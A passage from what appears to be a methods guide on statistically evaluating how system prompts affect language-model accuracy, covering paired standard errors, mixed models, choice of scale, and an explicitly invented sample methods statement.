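If the two estimates are independent, the standard error is √(0.94² + 0.94²), or 1.33 points, and the p-value is about 0.45, which is almost no evidence that the prompt affects the models differently. If both models answered the same questions, the evaluator should calculate the difference between the two prompt effects on each question and find the standard error from those differences. Detecting a one-point difference between effects takes roughly twice as many questions as detecting a one-point effect, or about 13,800 at the earlier rate of disagreement.

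In a mixed model, the model × prompt term estimates how much the effect of a prompt differs between language models. *TRIAGE* (2024), a test of medical decisions in simulated mass-casualty events, includes this term. Every language model answered every question under nine combinations of prompt and syntax.

The two methods can disagree because they use different scales. On the log-odds scale, a rise from 50% to 55% is the same size as a rise from 90% to about 91.7%. A prompt could therefore have the same effect on two models in log-odds but very different effects in percentage points. Percentage points are easier to interpret when the question is how many more answers will be right. Whichever scale is used, the plan should specify it before anyone sees the results.

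### A sample methods statement

This statement reports the invented 1,000-question example:

> We tested whether the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant." changes Model X's accuracy compared with an empty system prompt, and registered this as our main comparison before the first run. We used the model version of 3 November 2026 and checked the formatted text to confirm that the template added no default prompt. The user message, answer format, reasoning level (medium) and temperature (1.0) were the same in both conditions. We sent 1,000 questions under each prompt in random order, with a new conversation for each. We retried failed calls up to five times, and all eventually succeeded. We counted refusals and unreadable replies as wrong. Model X answered 752 questions correctly with the empty prompt and 740 with the assistant prompt, a difference of −1.2 percentage points (95% paired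 interval −3.0 to +0.6; exact McNemar p = 0.24). It answered 50 questions correctly only with the empty prompt and 38 only with the assistant prompt. There were no refusals, but five replies were unreadable with the empty prompt and 19 with the assistant prompt. A second run with the empty prompt gave a different result on 70 questions. The test had 80% power to detect a difference of about 2.6 points. We have published the prompts, questions, replies and scoring code.
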